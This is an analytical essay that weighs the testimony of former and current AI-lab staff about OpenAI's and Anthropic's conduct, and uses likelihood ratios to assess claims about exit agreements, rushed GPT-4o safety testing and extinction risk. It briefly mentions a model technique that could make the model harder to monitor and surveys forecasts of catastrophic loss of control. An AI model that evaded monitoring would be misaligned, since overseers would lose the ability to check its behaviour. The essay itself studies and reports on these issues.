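The confirmed part of the story counts mainly against Microsoft. According to Madhyamam, The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The complaint against OpenAI is that its leaders handled the breach badly. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, also reports that Altman failed to tell the board. It adds that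 in winter 2022 he told directors the joint committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one.

Jacob Hilton told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". He worked at OpenAI at the time, so he may have seen this for himself. But he later signed three joint documents with Kokotajlo, and either man could have been the other's source. Minutes of the safety board's next meeting would be better evidence of whether OpenAI ignored the breach than a third former colleague's account.

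### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew unusually quick support from people still at Anthropic. Many of them share his beliefs about AI risk, so they might have agreed with his forecasts even if he had seen nothing at the company. Their agreement may therefore be less of an admission than it looks, even though they work for the company he criticised.

American evidence law offers a way to sort their statements, because its rule on admissions also covers what an employee says about matters within his job while he still has it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger is probably as well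 placed as anyone to know that, and his statement does not flatter his employer or his own team. It also goes beyond Coxon's post, which Stanciuc summarises as complaining that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure the companies are under.

Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon had attributed Anthropic's behaviour only to distrust of rivals. Marks's mention of commercial pressure makes his account less flattering to the industry than Coxon's.

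| Coxon's claim | What people still at the labs said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks agreed, and Hubinger gave his own estimate | Confirmed for some of the staff |
| Anthropic feels locked in a race | Marks described the same fear of competitors | Confirmed as a motive |
| Executives play down their fears in public | Marks said more senior staff were more concerned | Partly supported |
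| OpenAI's staff have not absorbed the stakes | OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution" | Unconfirmed, with slight evidence against it |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best | Unconfirmed |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Hubinger put the risk above 10 per cent within ten years | Repeated as a forecast |

Shared beliefs matter most in the last row. Hubinger's forecast also covered a longer period than Coxon's. The 2022 AI Impacts survey is better support, since it reached researchers far outside the company. According to Nolan, its typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, but that is still an opinion about the future.

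The reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the easiest to read too much into. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that he told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models. But in an essay published the day before the interview, Amodei had written that pacing AI did not mean halting training or technical progress. He accepted that the danger was real but did not concede that his company was behaving irresponsibly.

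It is hard to say how far Amodei's statement went against Anthropic's interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and most chief executives would avoid discussing extinction with investors. But fear of AI also supports Anthropic's argument for its own existence, that a careful company should be at the front. Amodei would probably have said something similar whether or not Coxon was right about the company's conduct, so his agreement is little evidence for that claim.

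paddo also counts Joe Benton among the people who confirmed Coxon's account from inside. But Benton, Coxon's old teammate, had already left Anthropic, so he belongs with the former colleagues at the bottom of the ranking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has fewer obvious ties to Coxon, but his call for caution did not endorse any particular accusation.

### People who left over other matters

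If the critics agree only because they belong to the same circle, people with different interests should have fewer complaints. Three people who left OpenAI between 2024 and 2026 can help test this because none of them gave catastrophic risk as their main reason for leaving.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. Wired reported that he told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Zoë Hitzig, also an economist, resigned in February 2026 as OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that she didn't think advertising was immoral, but feared that a company with a record of people's most private thoughts would come under growing pressure to exploit it.

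Suchir Balaji spent nearly four years at OpenAI, where he helped gather the internet data it used to train its models. He left in August 2024 and told the New York Times that October that he believed this use broke copyright law. He was a first-hand witness to what OpenAI collected, but judges have to decide whether the collection was illegal. He died that November, so nobody can ask him for more detail.

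None of the three corroborates the claim that OpenAI skipped safety tests or gave its safety team too little computing power. Under Lord Reading's test, their accounts are not even evidence about the same event. At most, Cunningham and Hitzig support a broader claim, that OpenAI lets commercial interests override other commitments. Jan Leike said something similar when he complained about "shiny products". Balaji's complaint supports this claim less, because a research laboratory with no products could also have copied the data.

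They do show that discontent at OpenAI reached beyond people who worried about extinction. Their complaints concern different events, so one person's mistake would not have produced all three. However, Cunningham and Hitzig knew each other. Both helped write *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of the product, and they may well have discussed the company. Cunningham later joined METR, which gives him a tie to the AI safety field that he may not have had when he wrote his message.

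It is also easier to find support for a broad claim. Suppose that in any given year a well-run company has a 10 per cent chance of a public resignation over each of ten subjects, such as advertising, copyright, research, military work and pay. It would have about a one-in-three chance of at least three such resignations within two years. Anyone who starts with a list of angry resignations and then looks for a theme will nearly always find one. It is better to settle on the claim first and then ask whether Hitzig or Balaji saw anything relevant to it.

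### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Witnesses in court risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can ask how they know what they claim. Several people who had criticised OpenAI testified under these conditions in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The trial's subject limits what a reader can learn from it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that the jurors found against Musk, but they were deciding his legal claims, so the verdict does not mean that they disbelieved his witnesses about safety.

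Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified for Musk's side. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that the company had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. After Altman's return in 2023, she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She was on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of human-level AI and how to reduce them. In late 2024 she learned that the company would dissolve the team, and she left after finding no other job there where she could continue the work.

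Campbell witnessed the end of her own team directly, and OpenAI could easily have disproved her account of it in court if it were false. Her opinion that the company would struggle to fulfil its mission without such teams is more open to dispute. She had already signed the 2025 court brief, as Rosemary Campbell, so her testimony did not add another critic to the group, though it added detail to her account and exposed it to challenge.

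She made at least one statement that did not help the side that called her. According to a news report reposted by SarkariForms, she said that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. A witness who only wanted to help Musk would have avoided saying this, so it makes her criticism of OpenAI more credible. However, she had worked at OpenAI and not at xAI, so her comparison rests on much less knowledge of xAI.

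McCauley testified by recorded deposition. She had joined the board in 2018, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and resigned after his return. She told the court that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, and described repeated crises caused by his behaviour. She can speak first-hand about the board's doubts and what Altman said at its meetings. But some of her testimony, as The Mendocino Voice summarises it, relayed what the directors were hearing from others, including reports of a toxic culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. To confirm those reports, a reader needs accounts from the people who made them.

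According to the SarkariForms report, McCauley said Altman wrongly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo had legal clearance to skip the safety board before its launch in India. But OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a year after the Bing test in India. Either McCauley or the reporter seems to have combined Mira Murati's story about GPT-4 Turbo with the separate story about GPT-4 and Bing. Even without this apparent mix-up, the report would not provide a second witness to Murati's conversation, because McCauley was not part of it.

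Murati's sworn statement that Altman misled her about the legal advice is the strongest evidence from the group on his honesty. In testimony quoted by Khaleej Times, she also said that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. She has no known tie to the circle around Kokotajlo. McCauley and Toner are closer to it, since McCauley had been a trustee of the effective-altruist charity Effective Ventures and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, one of effective altruism's main funders.

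David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave expert testimony, for which he charged $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was asked to assume the accusation was true, his testimony adds no evidence for it.

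The defendants testified too. According to Axios, Altman told the jury that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children after his death. That testimony helps explain why Musk sued and why he might want to portray OpenAI's former staff in a particular way. It does not contradict Campbell's account of her team or Murati's account of the safety board, since neither account relied on Musk.

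### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The dispute over Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni began when the Wall Street Journal reported their dismissal on 1 October. OpenAI said then that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later the three published a four-page letter and separate statements. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) set out both sides.

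Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The three gave different reasons for their dismissals:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
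- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did.
- Balesni blamed the three dismissals on their having put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their letter, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them with people at other companies.

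They also denied leaking concerns about Astra, OpenAI's latest model, to the news site The Information. The site had reported on 1 September that a technique behind the model could make it harder to monitor.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. In its public statement, quoted by ABC News, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what any of the three had shared or opened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions on 23 October.

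The two accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests. Korbak could have lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and OpenAI could sincerely believe those communications broke its information rules. The dispute would then be over whether he went beyond his instructions or the company punished him for doing his job well. Wang also acknowledges that she had access to an executive's email, which helps OpenAI's case. Someone inventing a story of retaliation would probably have left that out, though she may have expected the company to mention it.

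Their agreement with one another is weak evidence, because they wrote the letter together and only Korbak was told that METR was the problem. Wang's stated reason is unrelated to METR. Balesni witnessed what managers said at the dismissal, but the claim about the company's motive is an inference. OpenAI's account has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the statements printed in several newspapers all come from the company, which made the decision and now has to defend it.

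The timing of the dismissals favours the researchers only slightly. It looks suspicious because METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, and two of the people closest to the investigation were gone by early October. But people who work with an outside investigator also handle more confidential material than most of their colleagues, and have more chances to break the rules on sharing it. We would therefore expect some of the dismissed staff to come from that investigation whether the lab was retaliating or enforcing its rules.

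OpenAI's silence about the details is similarly ambiguous. Employers often keep personnel findings private to avoid a lawsuit, but a company with weak findings would want to do the same. If Korbak is right that nobody gave him the reason in writing, that counts somewhat more against OpenAI, which could have given him a letter without publishing anything.

Existing records could settle much of this. METR should have its own copies of what Korbak sent, and it can compare them with the terms on which OpenAI let it investigate. METR has an interest in keeping OpenAI's cooperation, but that would make it less likely to take Korbak's side without good reason. The IT department should have a dated record of Wang's request to give up access to the email account. OpenAI could let an outside lawyer examine its investigation and report on whether the company had dismissed staff outside the safety team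 for the same conduct.

Until someone produces those records, the dismissals should not be used to corroborate what earlier critics said about OpenAI, because they are consistent with both retaliation and a real breach of the rules. The three researchers also warned that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access. That warning is easier to check than anyone's motive, because METR will know whether it happens.

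## Three claims assessed with numbers

The critics' claims require very different amounts of trust. Anyone can read OpenAI's exit papers to check whether they contained a certain clause. The evidence on whether the company let launch dates override safety work is mostly what people say they saw there. Nobody can yet observe whether the labs will cause human extinction.

The probabilities and likelihood ratios below are illustrative judgements, since nobody has measured them. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic. Each claim starts at a probability of 10 per cent for a reader who doubts it and 50 per cent for a reader with no view.

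### Claim A: OpenAI tied equity to silence

The claim is that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The claim does not cover whether OpenAI ever took anyone's shares or whether Sam Altman knew about the clause.

The signed exit papers that Vox published and Altman's admission are together enough to establish the claim. Papers like these might be a thousand times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Altman's admission adds perhaps another factor of 10, and not more, because he was answering a report about the same agreements. The combined likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises the probability of the claim from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent, without counting any former employee's testimony.

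Adding eight former employees, each with a ratio of 3, brings the reader to 99.97 per cent if all eight are repeating one source, and to practical certainty if they are fully independent. Their ties therefore change the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

William Saunders could be one of those witnesses. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, he told a Senate subcommittee under oath that every departing employee received the agreement. He could vouch first-hand only for his own copy, but a reader no longer needs him to prove that the clause existed. His testimony is more useful on how the agreement affected people who were thinking of speaking out, which the papers cannot show.

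### Claim B: launch dates overrode safety work

The claim that "OpenAI put products before safety" is too vague to test. A more precise version is that in 2023 and 2024 the company's leaders repeatedly set a launch date and fitted the safety work into the time available, even when safety staff wanted more time.

Jan Leike's resignation thread of 17 May 2024 is the best-known evidence, but it fits this version badly. Leike co-led the Superalignment team, about 25 people who studied how to control AI systems smarter than humans. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time (Fortune, 2024). His specific complaint was about computing power, and he did not name a launch date or a test that was cut short.

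Other people supported him on the computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six sources who said the team never got close to the 20 per cent that OpenAI had publicly promised it. Five said the shortage worsened after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, and the sixth said it had been there from the start. OpenAI still told senators in July 2024 that it would uphold the promise, according to NDTV. Both sides may have had a case, because one of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20 per cent, and OpenAI could have left most of it to the last of the four years. Either way, a company can give its long-term research too little computing power and still test each product properly, so these six people are not witnesses to claim B.

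Saunders's testimony is much more relevant. He told senators in September 2024 that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). In answer to a question, he explained that the company would tell customers a product would ship by a certain date, then decide how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. He did not name a product. He had worked on alignment research for three years, so he may have seen this happen or heard about it from the people who ran the tests.

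The most detailed accounts concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. In a July report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, the Washington Post cited three anonymous sources who said that staff had felt pressure to rush a new safety protocol to meet the launch date. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and one person said, "We basically failed at the process."

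*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published in Fortune that October, gave a similar account. One source called the launch chaotic. Another said that safety staff had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. According to that source, they pleaded with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time, and she told them the date could not move. Google was due to present its own products on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to go first. A source also said that Altman had pushed out o1, a reasoning model released in September, over the objections of many teams, partly to impress investors.

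These articles and statements contain eight reports:

| Who reported it | Position | Product described |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment until May 2024 | None named |
| William Saunders | Researcher on that team until February 2024 | None named |
| Three people who spoke to the Post | Familiar with the testing; one said "we" | GPT-4o |
| Two people who spoke to Fortune | At least one familiar with the rollout | GPT-4o |
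| One person who spoke to Fortune | Familiar with a dispute among executives | o1 |

### People who agreed but do not count

Several other people agreed with these accounts without having seen a launch override safety work. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal read out part of Leike's thread and asked all the witnesses whether they agreed with it from first-hand experience. Margaret Mitchell said she did, but she had worked at Google and Microsoft, so her answer is evidence about the industry rather than about OpenAI.

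Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, cited GPT-4o at the same hearing, passing on concerns that staff had raised after she left the board. Senator Josh Hawley read her Altman's assurance that OpenAI tests its systems extensively before release, and asked if it was accurate. She conceded that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and said the real question was how much testing is enough.

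Piedmont Exedra summarises Rosie Campbell's trial testimony as being about a general shift from research to products. Murati's evidence that Altman misled her about a safety review may even count slightly against claim B. AI Directory reports that she said she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If so, the review took place regardless of what Altman had said.

### Sorting the eight reports

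Safety staff want more time even at a careful company, so a report of rushed work is only moderate evidence. Suppose each of the eight people would be willing to give such a report with probability 0.6 if the habit existed and 0.2 if it did not, a ratio of 3. This ratio gives Leike's statement too much weight, because he spoke about priorities rather than rushed work.

If the eight reports are independent, their joint likelihood ratio is 3⁸, or 6,561, and a reader who started at 10 per cent would end at 99.9 per cent. But Leike was Saunders's manager for much of his time at OpenAI, and Saunders told the senators how much he respected Leike's judgement. The five people who spoke about GPT-4o described the same event, and some of them may have spoken to both newspapers. Grouping the reports by team and event leaves three clusters: the Superalignment pair, the GPT-4o accounts and the o1 account.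 The joint ratio is then 27, and the same reader would end at 75 per cent.

The reports can also be grouped by whether they may share sources. The six anonymous accounts could come from as few as three people, because Fortune's sources for both models may be among those who had already spoken to the Post. Grouping the anonymous accounts together leaves two clusters, which give a ratio of 9 and move a reader who started at 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If all the reports come from one source, the ratio is 3 and the reader ends at 25 per cent.

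These accounts are unlikely to share a single source. Saunders had resigned before the GPT-4o tests, and o1 came out four months after them. The Post and Fortune also differ on whether the GPT-4o testers had a week or nine days. That suggests Fortune did more than rewrite the Post's story, though two people who took part could easily count the days differently. Fortune said it had independently confirmed parts of an earlier Wall Street Journal account, but its reporters may have reached the same sources.

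Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the eight reports form three clusters, a 40 per cent chance that they form two and a 10 per cent chance that they form one. The probability of all eight reports appearing is then 0.312 if the habit existed and 0.04 if it did not, so they are 7.8 times as likely if it existed. The doubtful reader should then put the probability that the habit existed at 46 per cent, and the undecided reader should put it at 89 per cent.

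Treating each cluster as one witness understates the evidence a little, because a second witness to the same event still adds something. If the extra witnesses raised each cluster's ratio from 3 to 4, the three clusters would have a combined ratio of 64 and the doubtful reader would reach 88 per cent. Lowering the ratios changes the result more. Someone who thinks that safety staff complain about deadlines nearly everywhere might put the false-report probability at 0.4. Each cluster would then have a ratio of only 1.5, the combined ratio would be 3.4, and the doubtful reader would reach only 27 per cent.

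### OpenAI's replies

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the GPT-4o tests, defended them to the Post anonymously. He said a week had been enough for them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its methods. He recalled the team's reaction as "Let's not do it again". Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

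This is close to an admission of a narrower claim, that OpenAI squeezed the GPT-4o tests to fit a launch date. If a company would concede that much one time in five when the claim was true and one time in 500 when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 100. The GPT-4o cluster raises the ratio to 300, which brings even the doubtful reader to 97 per cent. The concession is much weaker evidence that OpenAI does this habitually, because a company that normally gives its testers enough time could still squeeze the tests for one launch.

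Some of the evidence points the other way. The preparedness representative said that he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would keep the launch date but release an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. Kahn and colleagues also reported that Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked for time. This came from sources who were otherwise critical, which makes it more credible. Together, these facts might be half as likely if the habit existed as if it did not. That would reduce the ratio from 27 to 13.5 and the doubtful reader's probability from 75 to 60 per cent.

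OpenAI's other replies are harder to use. One of Fortune's sources said that a researcher later found GPT-4o might exceed the company's own limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI blamed a flaw in those later tests and stood by its original "medium" rating. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is reassuring about the model, but it does not show that the tests were adequate, because a model can be safe even if its testing was rushed. For o1, the company offered a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who praised its "rigorous evaluations". Directors usually learn about a launch from staff reports, so they may never have heard the objections that Fortune's source described.

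Records could narrow the range far more than another interview could. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of GPT-4o's risks before the launch, and the company should know when the scorecard arrived and how long the group had to read it. Any messages in which safety staff asked Murati for more time would also be dated.

### Claim C: a substantial risk of human extinction

The claim about extinction is a forecast, so insiders can offer only expert opinion on it. They may know sooner than others how capable the next model is, or how badly a safety method works, but the arguments they use to predict extinction from those facts are mostly public.

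Their estimates also differ too much for inside knowledge to have settled the question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei's often-quoted 10 to 25 per cent is for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive.

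The risk counts as "substantial" here if a fully informed and impartial person would put it at 10 per cent or more. If the published arguments point the right way two times in three, agreement among experts who read them correctly has a joint likelihood ratio of at most 2, however many experts there are. That would raise a reader's confidence that the risk is substantial from 10 per cent to at most 18 per cent, or from 50 per cent to at most 67 per cent. A new experiment or argument could raise these figures further.

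### What wider groups of researchers think

Researchers outside the critics' circle are a better check than more insiders. The largest survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, drew answers from 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the survey's question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment had a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

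*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers surveyed, depending on how the question was worded, see at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If "substantial" means 10 per cent, then between a large minority and about half of the field accept Claim C. If it means 5 per cent, half of the researchers accept it. A 5 per cent chance may well be enough for a legislator, since no regulator would approve an aircraft with a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone on board.

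Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others who thought the risk negligible declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. About one in seven of those invited replied, so the effect could be large.

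Open questions produce very different answers. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) says that when a University College London survey asked researchers what worried them, only 3 per cent raised extinction. The article is advocacy, so readers should check the figure against the survey before relying on it. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't contradict a median of 5 per cent. Somebody who gives extinction a 1 in 20 chance may still name misinformation or unemployment first, because they think those harms are far more likely.

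Researchers' lower estimates may also be partly due to unfamiliarity. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This is a reason to give safety specialists' opinions some extra weight, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so their fear may partly explain their familiarity.

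A public event at Harvard University shows how strongly self-selection can affect such figures. Before it began, the audience's median estimate of the risk was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience were not AI researchers, their question added a condition that the 2023 survey lacked, and considerable advances in AI in the two years between the surveys may have raised estimates everywhere. But people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried than average, and the same must be true of people who choose to make it their career.

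Forecasters give lower figures for extinction. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 points of that from AI. Forecasts for lesser disasters are much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts from May and June 2026 of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. On these forecasts, critics have broad support for saying that AI is likely to do serious harm, but not for saying that it is likely to cause extinction.

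One way to combine the estimates is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean, weighting each group equally. With surveyed researchers at 5 per cent, Metaculus at 3 per cent and the three insiders as one group at their middle figure of 50 per cent, the combined risk is 11 per cent. Counting each insider separately raises it to 17 per cent, while using Hubinger's 10 per cent for the whole group gives 5 per cent. The estimates cover different periods and outcomes, so none of these results is precise, but the highest is more than three times the lowest because of how the three outspoken insiders are counted.

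### The results together

For claim C, the percentages in the table are the reader's confidence that the risk is at least 10 per cent, not estimates of the risk itself.

| Claim | Ratio | From 10% | From 50% | Assumption that most affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: OpenAI tied equity to silence | 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% | The published exit papers are genuine |
| B, narrow: OpenAI squeezed the GPT-4o tests to fit a date | 300 | 97% | 99.7% | Companies rarely concede such things falsely |
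| B, habit: eight independent reports | 6,561 | 99.9% | 99.98% | No speaker influenced another or spoke twice |
| B, habit: three clusters | 27 | 75% | 96% | The o1 source is a different person from the GPT-4o sources |
| B, habit: three clusters, less the contrary evidence | 13.5 | 60% | 93% | The fallback plan was a real constraint |
| B, habit: two clusters | 9 | 50% | 90% | The anonymous sources overlap |
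| B, habit: one cluster | 3 | 25% | 75% | Every report goes back to one source |
| C: the risk of extinction is substantial | At most 2 | 18% | 67% | The published arguments are right two times in three |

The reader's starting estimate matters least for claim A. On the habit in claim B, two readers who both accept three clusters and the contrary evidence still end at 60 and 93 per cent because they began with different estimates. They should compare their reasons for those estimates, such as how often other technology companies let a deadline determine their testing, before arguing further about Leike and Saunders.

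### Errors to check for

The easiest mistake is to count a witness twice, because official documents repeat press reports. Saunders said in a podcast that he had seen "rushed and not very solid" safety work. The Post quoted the podcast, and a letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office quoted the Post without naming Saunders. He then testified to the Senate and attached the "Right to Warn" letter, which he had signed. A reader who gave each of these five appearances a ratio of 3 and multiplied them would credit one man with a ratio of 243. Senator Grassley also cited the Post's GPT-4o report in a letter to OpenAI, so the same three anonymous sources now appear in letters from two senators.

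Repetition can also make one person's opinion look like a group's. The letter from Senator Warren's office says that the employees who published the open letter announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words are not in the open letter, but they closely match what Daniel Kokotajlo said about his own resignation.

Readers who distrust the critics are more likely to discount the same tie twice. Saunders's years under Leike are a reason to doubt that he adds much to Leike's account, but putting the two men in one cluster already allows for that. Saunders's own ratio should not be cut as well, since having a manager does not make anyone a worse observer. A general fear of AI is different, because it could make each speaker quicker to see recklessness. If it lowers every ratio from 3 to 2, three clusters have a joint ratio of 8 and the doubtful reader reaches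 47 per cent. If that reader then merges all the clusters because the speakers share the fear, the joint ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 18 per cent. Merging them would need separate evidence, for example that the o1 source got the story from a GPT-4o tester.

If all eight reports of rushed safety work go back to one person, that person may still be right, as Kokotajlo's source was about Microsoft's test in India. The doubtful reader should still raise their estimate that the claim is true from 10 to 25 per cent. To end below 10 per cent, the reader would need evidence against the claim itself, such as dated records of OpenAI postponing launches whenever its safety staff asked for more time.
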